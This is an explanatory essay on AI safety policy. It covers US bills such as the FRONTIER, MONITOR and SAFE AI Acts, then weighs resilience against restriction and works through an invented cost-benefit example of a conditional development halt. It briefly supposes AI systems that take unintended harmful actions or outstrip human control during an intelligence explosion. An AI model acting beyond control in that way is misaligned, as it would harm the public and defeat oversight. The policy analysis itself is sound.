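The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to publish information about their largest models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original version would have replaced state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. It would probably work best if the dangers grew slowly enough for regulators to learn from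 incidents.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would protect customers, but an intelligence explosion could begin with a model that a company used only in its own research. Amodei's principles cover this case by requiring a risk assessment when a company begins training a leading model or using it internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. Several forecasters expect fully automated AI research before then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also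 describes politics as slow-moving.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that governments should focus on making society harder to damage. Restrictions on who may build powerful AI are difficult to enforce, and they leave the technology in fewer hands, so a single failure or abuse can do more harm. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

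Resilience measures matter more because AI abilities spread quickly. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills, so holding back a dangerous model may delay misuse by less than a year. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when defenders can use the most advanced AI before similar models become widely available. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer no matter who builds the next model. Resilience is also useful if superintelligence never comes, since people need protection from ordinary hackers and natural pandemics.

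Resilience has limits. Stronger defences do little against an official who already controls them. Jones points out that an attacker needs only one weak link, which gives an advantage to attackers who can search millions of systems at once. A society prepared for human criminals could also still be helpless against an AI far more capable than its defences. Resilience is the stronger policy against misuse of AI at roughly today's level, while restriction is more useful against systems that nobody yet knows how to control. The two can work together, because a slowdown gives defenders time to repair more systems.

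### Choosing when the odds are in dispute

Suppose one group of advisers gives a dangerous intelligence explosion a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 5 per cent. In this invented example, the explosion would cause $400 billion of damage. The government could prevent all of it by acting beforehand, either with better security, which would cost $10 billion, or with a year-long halt to development, which would cost $100 billion.

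A measure is worthwhile if the damage it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that damage, exceeds its cost. Security would cost 10 to prevent damage of 400, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 2.5 per cent, and both groups should support it. They disagree about the halt because it would cost 100 and is worthwhile only above 25 per cent. So the dispute over dates matters only for measures that cost between 5 and 50 per cent of the damage they would prevent.

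The government could instead pass a law that halts development only if an agreed warning sign appears. Suppose the sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where an explosion is coming and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. If it appeared, the more sceptical group would raise its estimate from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, enough to support a halt. If it did not, the more worried group would lower its estimate from 50 per cent to 18 per cent and could accept carrying on.

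| Policy | Expected net benefit at 5 per cent | Expected net benefit at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Better security now | $10 billion | $190 billion |
| Halt now | −$80 billion | $100 billion |
| Halt only after the warning | $2.5 billion | $115 billion |
| The same, if half the true warnings come too late | −$5.5 billion | $35 billion |

Both groups prefer the conditional halt to halting immediately or never halting. But the sceptical group gains only $2.5 billion from it, so the evaluators and legal arrangements it requires must cost less than that.

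Money is a poor measure of damage that could include human extinction, because even a tiny probability of a large enough loss would justify almost any expense. But halting AI development could also cause deaths by delaying medicines, and a government strong enough to enforce a halt worldwide might abuse that power. Those harms belong in the calculation too, and people will disagree about them even if they agree on the probability of extinction.

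The compromise also depends on getting the warning in time. If half the true warnings came too late, the group at 50 per cent would want to halt now, and the group at 5 per cent would refuse to halt at all. Late warnings are more likely in a fast intelligence explosion, so the case for setting up independent evaluators and agreeing on a warning sign beforehand is much stronger than the case for waiting until forecasters agree.
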